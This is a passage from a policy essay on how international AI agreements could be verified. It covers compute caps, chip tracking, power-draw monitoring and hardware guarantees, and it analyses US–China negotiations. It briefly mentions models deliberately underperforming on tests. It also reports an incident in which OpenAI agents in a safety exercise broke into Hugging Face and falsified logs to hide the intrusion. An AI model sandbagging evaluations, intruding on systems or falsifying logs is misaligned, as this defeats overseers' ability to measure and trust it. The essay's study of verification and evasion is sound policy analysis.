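An easier check is to repeat some of the tests through the developer's public service after release. This doesn't work for models that a company keeps for itself. Scher and Thiergart point out that two important uses of advanced AI, developing more AI and conducting cyber operations, may be difficult to detect from outside. A pledge that applied only at release would not cover either use before then.

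Better security cannot establish whether the tests measure the danger, because that is a scientific question. Testers may not know how to elicit everything a model can do, and a developer, or the model itself, may deliberately make it perform badly. Inspectors could therefore confirm that a reassuring test result was genuine and still misjudge how dangerous the model is.

### Keeping humans in military decisions

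A drone that needs an operator's approval for each strike can look exactly like one that doesn't. The difference may be a software setting, which an army could change minutes after the inspectors left. Counting missiles helped to enforce the INF Treaty, but counting drones would not show which ones need approval.

Tamper-resistant records could show that an officer had approved each strike, but not whether the officer had thought about it or had just pressed a button every few seconds. The records would also reveal what an army attacks and how, so no army would want to hand them over during a war, when the promise matters most.

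Most of the six layers would be of little use here because Baker and colleagues designed them for work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months, whereas a weapon may need only a single small chip. Interviews and whistleblowers could still reveal that commanders had abandoned human control, but armed forces punish disclosures more severely than companies do.

Scher and Thiergart consider training AI systems to refuse certain acts, such as a military first strike. They regard the methods as immature, and inspectors would also have to confirm that an army was using the system it had shown them. For now, a government could publish its operating rules. It could also invite foreign officers to watch an exercise, as European states did under the Vienna Document, though the army might behave differently when unobserved.

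### Ten thousand chips for a hundred days

A limit on training compute is easier to check than the other three commitments, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Suppose a country declares a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that training uses 40% of their capacity. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the data centre can perform:

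10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

That is three and a half times the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks. An inspector who has counted the chips can set an upper limit without relying on the 40% figure, because even at full speed the chips could perform only 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. If a treaty capped training runs at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the chip count alone would be enough to show that this data centre had not broken the cap in that time, since doing so would take almost 116 days at full speed.

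A cap of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would be harder to check, because the data centre could exceed it using 29% of its chips' time. The operator would have to show that at least 71% went on permitted work, which both reports call compute accounting. If inspectors assumed that a secret run might be perfectly efficient, the required share would rise to 88%. The treaty would also have to define an operation, since chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run that officially needs 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP uses 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

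These limits hold only if there are no undeclared chips. At 40% efficiency, about 2,900 hidden chips could reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. They could be in several buildings, because developers are getting better at spreading a training run across sites. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to monitor data centres with only hundreds or a few thousand AI chips.

Better algorithms weaken the limit even when the chip count is right. If they halved the compute a model needed, a training run of 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would achieve what used to take 10<sup>25</sup>. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring more data centres under inspection.

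Developers also use a lot of compute after the initial training. They train the model further on particular skills, and they can run it for longer on each question, which often improves the answers. Once the country in the example had finished its permitted run, it could use all 10,000 chips for these purposes for the next 100 days. This would break the rules only if the cap also covered these uses.

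### Which methods are ready?

Scher and Thiergart rated each method's feasibility and estimated how long it would take to develop, counting from November 2024.

| Method | What it would show | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and physical counts | Where declared chips are | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | New data centres and power supplies | High | Under 1 year |
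| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any violation, if someone talks | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | That the groups are not training together | High | Under 1 year |
| Power readings compared with approved work | That chips are doing what they did before | High | Under 2 years |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | High | 2–4 years |
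| Matching hashes in protected hardware | That two models are the same | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Re-running parts of declared work | That the declared work happened | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Guarantee processors attached to chips | What a chip has or has not done | Medium | 2–5 years |

Two years later, governments should in principle be able to use the first five. But the estimates depended on somebody doing the work, and Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no attention. They expected that a determined state could get around the technical layers until that changed. Much of the progress since then consists of laboratory tests, simulations and designs.

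### Finding the chips

Inspectors could look for AI chips or for the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres. Inspectors would record each chip as it left the plant, count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to make sure nobody moved them. They could check random samples instead of every chip.

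Older chips are a problem because nobody kept such records when they were made. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. Governments could trace many of them through sales records, but a state that wanted a secret reserve would have had years to build one.

Satellites can spot a large construction site with its own power supply, but they are unlikely to show whether the building contains AI chips or ordinary servers. A state could also build underground. Whistleblowers and foreign intelligence services might still expose such a site, because builders, electricians and suppliers would have to keep it secret, as well as engineers.

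A chip could also help show its location. Servers in known places would send it a signal and time the reply, which cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply would prove that the chip is nearby. The chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, but if someone extracted the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place.

Governments that enforce export controls already need to know where chips end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes live video tours of data centres in which an auditor tells the operator where to point the camera. It describes the method as relatively well established but invasive, and suggests that export enforcement could test methods for later AI agreements. Physical inspection is harder to fake. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as usable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot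 provide continuous monitoring.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they could ask the operator to keep records of each training run, including its data, settings and regular copies of the weights. They would choose random sections of the run and repeat them on a computer that both sides trusted. If repeating a section from one saved copy produced the next, that section was probably genuine. This takes far less compute than repeating the whole run. The method can confirm that declared training happened, but it cannot reveal other training on the same chips.

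Limiting fast connections between chips could make large training runs impractical. Thousands of chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas chips that answer text questions can work in small groups. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast connections only within groups of about 128 chips. Inspectors could verify this limit by checking the cables and installing cameras, without seeing any code. The restriction might also slow down services that handle images or video, and new methods of distributed training could make it ineffective.

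A gateway on a data centre's network would give inspectors more information. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed one that would record a hash of all data entering or leaving. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, but they could later pick some at random and ask the operator to produce the original data for checking in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the operator's records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have not built one. The gateway would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out over the network, but it would not directly stop the training, and guards would still have to make sure that nobody carried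 the model out.

Several tests in 2026 used power readings, which inspectors can take without relying on the operator's software. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He built a monitor using only readings from the chip's declared work, with no examples of AI training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

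This is a very good result for a single chip running a tiny model, but at the same rate 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could reduce the number by ignoring isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off many at once, but nobody has tried this in a real data centre. The monitor also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that if an operator ran training during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Inspectors would need to know exactly what was running during the recording, which might mean seeing the operator's code.

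Measuring a whole building's power use would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that detects training from the roughly once-a-second rise and fall in power as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute samples, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of the samples. Over a full day, however, inspectors would catch at least 87% of the runs that used this disguise, and in small trials it required 93–267% more compute. All the power data were simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

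It is much harder to work out from power readings how much computing took place. The same three researchers measured this on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). The energy that a calculation needs varies with the data and the number format, so one reading is consistent with quite different amounts of work. In simplified form, the most that a state could hide, as a share of the chips' full capacity, is:

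h × (r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>) / r<sub>hidden</sub> + e

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r<sub>high</sub> and r<sub>low</sub> are the most and least energy each declared operation might take, r<sub>hidden</sub> is the least energy a hidden operation might take, and e allows for uncertainty about cooling and other overheads. The spare time on the chips sets a second limit, and the lower of the two applies.

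In the worst case, Kimpson and colleagues could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. One schedule they tested actually hid at least 41%. When inspectors could also repeat the declared work and had other information about the chips, the amount of hidden work that could not be ruled out fell to 5.9%.

For the 10,000 chips in the example, 41% of capacity is about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, enough for a second, hidden training run as large as the declared one. At 5.9%, the figure is about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, half the EU's threshold. These figures are illustrative, since the A100 is an older chip and some of the hidden operations might be of little use for training. But they show how much more effective power metering is with access to the operator's work. States are likely to resist giving that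 access because of the transparency-security trade-off.

### Proving a fact without handing over the model

Inspectors may need to know only whether a training run exceeded a limit or whether a model failed a test. Baker and colleagues propose checking such facts in small computing centres that both sides help to guard. The inspectors would supply and secure the computers. The inspected state would control the outer room, search people as they left, block radio signals and limit how much information went out. It would bring its model or training records to the centre, and the inspectors might leave with a yes-or-no answer. The sensor at the Soviet missile plant under the INF Treaty worked on a similar principle.

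Sometimes a yes or no would not be enough, because inspectors might find something odd and want to run another test. Each extra answer would reveal a little more. If both governments trusted an AI system to investigate, they could erase its memory afterwards.

Engineers could also attach the check to each AI chip. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would place a small guarantee processor next to the chip inside a sealed case. The processor would monitor the chip's activity and sign a statement about it, for example that the chip had not taken part in a training run above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Other governments would see the statement but not the model. If someone tried to open the case, the device would disable itself or the chip.

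Hardware security has often failed, however. Baker and colleagues note that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated protections made by leading companies. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's protective technologies in 2024. A government could keep a chip in a laboratory for months and employ far more specialists than those researchers could. Companies usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once they have made the chip, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

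Each side would also worry about who made the device. China might suspect that an American processor contained a hidden way to spy on its models or switch off its chips, and the United States would have the same fear about a Chinese one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that governments design the processor together and justify every choice. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each could build its own processor, and the device would contain both and lock if their outputs differed. They would still need a case that both trusted, which they could perhaps get by putting one country's case inside the other's.

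Aarne and Petrie would also test one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If a factory had secretly altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The testers would then have to recognise the flaw, which might be very well hidden.

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the problem with a gateway in which passive pieces of glass split the light in the network cables, so that each country can check the signals with its own equipment. Neither has to trust a processor that the other made, but both still have to trust the arrangements for guarding the building, since the gateway cannot record data that leaves by another route.

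Even a trustworthy device would take time to develop and install. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers might need one or two years to develop a version that fits next to existing chips, and about another year to produce and install it. Building the guarantee into new AI chips would take longer, because companies would have to redesign the chips and then wait for the new ones to replace the old. Until then, states would own powerful chips without the guarantee, and inspectors would have to find and count those in person.

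## How may this pattern shape negotiations over frontier AI?

Inspectors can count chips only where governments have agreed to let them in. So far the leading AI states have agreed to hold talks, endorse principles and perhaps warn each other of accidents. These modest commitments could make a stronger agreement more likely, or states could settle for them instead.

### Stepping stone or substitute?

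The optimistic argument is that weak commitments give governments practice. Officials who carry out a commitment get to know their counterparts, agree on definitions and collect data. A treaty needs all three, and their absence is one obstacle to it. Once governments have them, the argument goes, they will be willing to promise more.

The pessimistic argument is that weak commitments relieve the pressure for stronger ones. Voters, scientists and other countries want governments to do something about AI, and a visible promise will satisfy some of them. A government that dislikes treaties can then cite its promise as proof that nothing more is needed. Without the promise, the pressure would have grown until the government accepted something stronger.

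The pledges may have made little difference either way. Optimists have to assume that governments would like more restraint and mainly lack the means to arrange it, but the American and Chinese records suggest that both would rather keep their freedom to build. Even some of the keenest supporters of a treaty doubt the pessimists' assumption that one was within reach. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and conceded that the political will for it does not yet exist.

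Some observations would favour one argument over the other.

| | Sign of a stepping stone | Sign of a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Later texts | More precise, with duties to report | The same promises, reworded |
| Staff and money | Governments fund offices to carry out the pledge | Nobody is responsible for it |
| Reasons for declining a treaty | Missing definitions or data | The pledge already covers the subject |
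| Supporters of a treaty | They keep pressing | Some stop, and cite the pledge |

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) recounts that the hotline the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 eventually led to a 1987 agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose role expanded in 2013 to include cyber crises. But the agreement came 24 years after the hotline, and neither limited any weapons. The same article warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.

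Governments at the AI summits seem to be making new pledges more than building on earlier ones. At Seoul, they promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, but at the next two summits they moved on to other subjects.

Talks between the United States and China have made more progress. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the two sides came to the first round in 2024 expecting different conversations about AI. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports that official talks then lapsed until May 2026. Since then, the two governments have added an incident channel, and Bessent has proposed exchanging testing methods.

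Earlier pledges may not have caused this, though it is what optimists would predict. Both governments may instead have become more worried about AI. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, suggest that Washington's approach changed after Anthropic limited the release of a powerful model called Mythos. They also note that Xi has repeatedly called for systems to warn of AI risks and respond to emergencies.

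Evidence for the substitute argument is also thin. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, report that federal bills on AI incidents and oversight have stalled in Congress. Opponents of those bills can cite the voluntary White House accord, but the bills might have stalled without it. Statements from legislators that they dropped their support because of the accord would be much better evidence.

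### Vetoes, elections and waiting

In a forum that decides by consensus, an agreement can go no further than the least willing government will accept. Suppose five governments would accept at most 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 foreign inspections a year. If all five must agree, there will be no inspections. The four willing governments could agree on two a year, but that would achieve little if the one that refused had the most advanced AI companies. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons ran into the same problem.

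Scher and colleagues propose starting with an executive council of only the United States and China and adding other countries later, partly because a small group can change the rules faster. Either country could still block the other, and all other countries would have to accept rules they had not written.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) give two reasons why a rival might doubt an American promise about the use of powerful AI. Governments change, and a new one may have different aims. The temptation to break the promise also grows if AI gives the United States a large advantage over everyone else. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit.

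If Trump made a pledge in December 2026, it would have about 25 months to run before the next president took office. Chinese negotiators will presumably offer less for two years of restraint than for ten. Even the two countries' trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China's leaders don't face competitive elections, but they can still reverse a policy.

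Each side may also wait for the other to accept inspectors first, because a country that opens its data centres alone gives away secrets and gets nothing in return. The two countries could admit inspectors at the same time, but the United States would expose more. Most AI chips are in American data centres (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*), so inspectors who went where the chips are would spend most of their time there.

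China has its own reason to resist a verifiable treaty. Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that Chinese state media have accused Washington of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Beijing might therefore ask Washington to relax its chip export controls before it admits inspectors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that American officials kept those controls out of the system they proposed in September. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should reject any deal that trades chips for safety commitments.

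Inspectors may have a much harder job by the time both governments are willing to accept them. Barnett classes a refusal to allow verification as reversible, because leaders can change their minds. But he thinks it would be difficult to recover chips that had spread to unknown places, and almost impossible to undo advances in training methods.

### What the companies know

Governments cannot share information they do not have. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI had built the underlying models and was running a safety exercise. The agents tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to VOA.

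The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, the American government could not have learned the cause from OpenAI for more than a week, because OpenAI did not know it.

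Lee and Hedlin write that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. California requires companies to report critical incidents to the state. The White House accord commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems but does not require them to notify a regulator. A separate body, Trump's Super Intelligence Force, is designing a reporting system but has no power to impose it.

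The main US federal centre for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, and British developers released one.

China's government has more power over its companies, but several agencies share the work of supervising AI. Another version of the same essay, Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, adds that many of China's best technical experts work at research institutes that cannot demand access to companies' most advanced models. Officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of such models, which suggests Beijing is aware of the problem.

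Companies could weaken an agreement without opposing it. If they report late or define incidents narrowly, their government may break a promise to another country without knowing it.

### How would the incident channel work?

The planned channel between the United States and China comes closest to testing the stepping-stone argument. Sedensky (2026) writes in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that the channel is meant to flag incidents that threaten national security. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

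Views on that threshold differ. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that accesses websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Karson and Koh would limit the channel to sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. The table applies these three standards to possible incidents, but its answers are judgements because none of the standards is precise.

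| Incident | Triolo's trigger | Chan's focus | Karson and Koh's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a foreign website and does little damage | Yes | No | No |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a foreign hospital | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Criminals steal a frontier model and spread copies | Not by itself | Not until they do harm | Yes |

A low threshold would produce many notifications, which officials might start to ignore, while a high one would leave the channel unused for years. Karson and Koh therefore want officials to exchange routine information between emergencies, so that both sides know the channel works.

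An AI hotline would also need someone to answer it. Chinese officials did not answer the existing hotline when Washington called after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The two defence ministries have their own telephone link, but calls require 48 hours' notice. Karson and Koh would put the AI channel in civilian agencies, which they think are less likely to cut contact during a dispute. They suggest pairing the foreign ministries with technical agencies, because a diplomat may not understand what has gone wrong. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

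Sisson also distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. A victim may be unable to tell which it is facing in the first few hours, so a prompt message from Washington that an American company had lost control of an agent could prevent retaliation. But Beijing would want some reason to believe the message, because a government that had ordered the attack could send the same one.

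The two governments have not agreed on any checks, but they could start with fairly undemanding ones. The sender could give the victim technical details to compare with its own network records, then send a fuller report within an agreed number of weeks. Each government could also list the foreign AI intrusions it had discovered at home and check how many the other had reported. None of these checks would reveal an incident that stayed inside a laboratory. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

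Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. If the channel is going to lead to more, signs should appear within a year or two, such as a federal reporting law, a published definition of an incident and staff assigned to answer calls.

### Public calls for limits

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including Nobel laureates, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with robust means of enforcement. No such agreement existed in early December 2026. The deadline was very ambitious, since it allowed about fifteen months and START had taken nine years to negotiate.

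Late in 2025, tens of thousands of people also signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, defined here as AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developing superintelligence was safe and the public supported it.

Some of the pressure comes from the industry. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists his three steps: placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

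Anthropic thus acted alone on the step that did not require it to slow down. Even so, the evaluators could give governments some of the information they lack, if the companies let them share what they find.

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the two governments to discuss pacing frontier AI in their September talks. Thorbecke writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Huawei chairman Eric Xu suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "feel the risks" that worry Americans. But China's latest AI safety framework, from September, warns that AI development is accelerating itself and might exceed human control.

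### From reassurance to a full treaty

Patell and Guest propose that the United States reassure its rivals about how it would use powerful AI, without necessarily limiting what it builds. They worry that a country that expected the United States to gain overwhelming power might attack first. The United States could make public promises that it would suffer for breaking, or take steps that would make it hard for it to threaten another country's survival. They admit that such promises would be hard to believe if the United States were certain to gain that power alone. They think reassurance is more feasible while rivals are unsure how powerful AI will become.

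Barnett wants governments to preserve the option of restricting AI later by tracking AI chips, funding monitoring technology and requiring companies to report capabilities, incidents and chip stocks. The United States and China could also tell each other where their major data centres are and how their most advanced systems are progressing. The locations should be easier to share, because large data centres are visible from space. Barnett also notes that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips, which is a reason to start tracking chips before treaty talks look serious.

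Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how a limit on training compute should end. He reviewed older weapons and environmental treaties and found that none specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Under his proposal, the limit would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for safely raising it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end the agreement. In extraordinary circumstances, a party could leave earlier with four months' notice.

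Finke bases the notice period on how fast a country outside the agreement could catch up. The quickest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so members should have time to respond. Short notice makes the agreement easier to join but less dependable for each member. The five-year term has a similar weakness, because a government that wanted to resume development could refuse every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to lapse. Finke acknowledges that companies could use the time before the limit expired to prepare for a rapid expansion.

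Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would go furthest. They would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with more than 16 chips as powerful as an H100 (a set worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. States would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The halt could last for decades.

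The limits are very low by current standards. The 10,000-chip data centre in the earlier example would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three days. At the same efficiency, 16 unmonitored chips would need about five years. But they could pass the lower threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 18 days, so the rule on approval would be much easier to break in secret than the outright ban.

| Proposal | Main commitment | Foreign checks | How it ends |
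|---|---|---|---|
| Karson and Koh | Warn each other of AI emergencies | None | Governments can renew it or stop using it |
| Patell and Guest | Show that AI will not threaten rivals' survival | Rivals judge the signals | A later government may reverse some measures |
| Barnett | Track chips and exchange information | Few at first | Governments decide |
| Finke | Cap training compute | Needed, but not the paper's subject | After 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension |
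| Scher and colleagues | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Inspectors with physical access | When development is safe |

Governments could adopt several of these in turn, and Scher and colleagues set out a staged plan. Many specialists would begin with a modest step. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, suggests that the two countries start with preventing misuse by non-state groups, where their interests overlap most. Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) calls for "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest and pragmatic.

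Joint research on verification could also start before anyone agrees on limits. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that the other side could check.

The case for going slowly depends on having enough time. If Barnett is right about the harm of waiting, governments should take the steps that keep inspection possible, especially chip tracking, before they trust each other enough to agree to inspections.

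### Would a treaty be evaded?

A state could evade a treaty by hiding chips, spreading a training run across small sites, or doing forbidden work in a military facility closed to inspectors. If it had already trained a forbidden model, it could not prove that it had deleted every copy. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, but nobody has an equivalent way to detect an AI system's harmful behaviour before it happens.

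Supporters of a compute limit reply that inspectors would measure chips and electricity, so they would not have to predict behaviour. A secret programme would also need researchers whose absence others might notice.

That is a good answer to large-scale cheating, but it becomes less convincing as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train today would therefore fit under a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in about two years at the slowest rate, or within seven months at the fastest.

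### Would it favour China?

Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead in AI, but argue that racing is more dangerous than losing that lead. They also consider the lead small, since an American pause might let the nearest Chinese company catch up in about six months. These arguments will persuade only people who share their view of the danger.

American policymakers might prefer a lopsided deal. McGuire has proposed seeking agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* disputes that approach, and it is hard to see why China would accept such a deal.

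The American and Chinese governments could both have reason to object to the same treaty. A limit that preserved today's gap between them would disappoint Americans who expect to pull further ahead and Chinese who expect to catch up. Whether either government accepts such a limit depends on how confident it is of winning the race and how dangerous it thinks the race is.

Patell and Guest answer a related objection, that reassuring an adversary is a concession. They argue that the United States would offer reassurance for its own benefit, to make a war less likely, and that it sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. This argument supports reassurance better than it supports a cap on training, because reassurance does not require the United States to give up its lead.

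### Would it stop useful research?

A ban above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would rule out training new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, but acknowledge that the world would lose some benefits of better ones. The restrictions on research are more troubling, because officials would have to decide which researchers could work on an improvement in training efficiency that might help a hospital build a cheaper diagnostic tool and also help someone evade the limit.

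Governments could reduce these losses by setting the limit higher, approving projects in narrow fields such as medicine, or adopting an expiry date like Finke's. A cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would directly affect far fewer developers, but it would allow much more capable models and so do less to reduce the danger that led people to propose a treaty.
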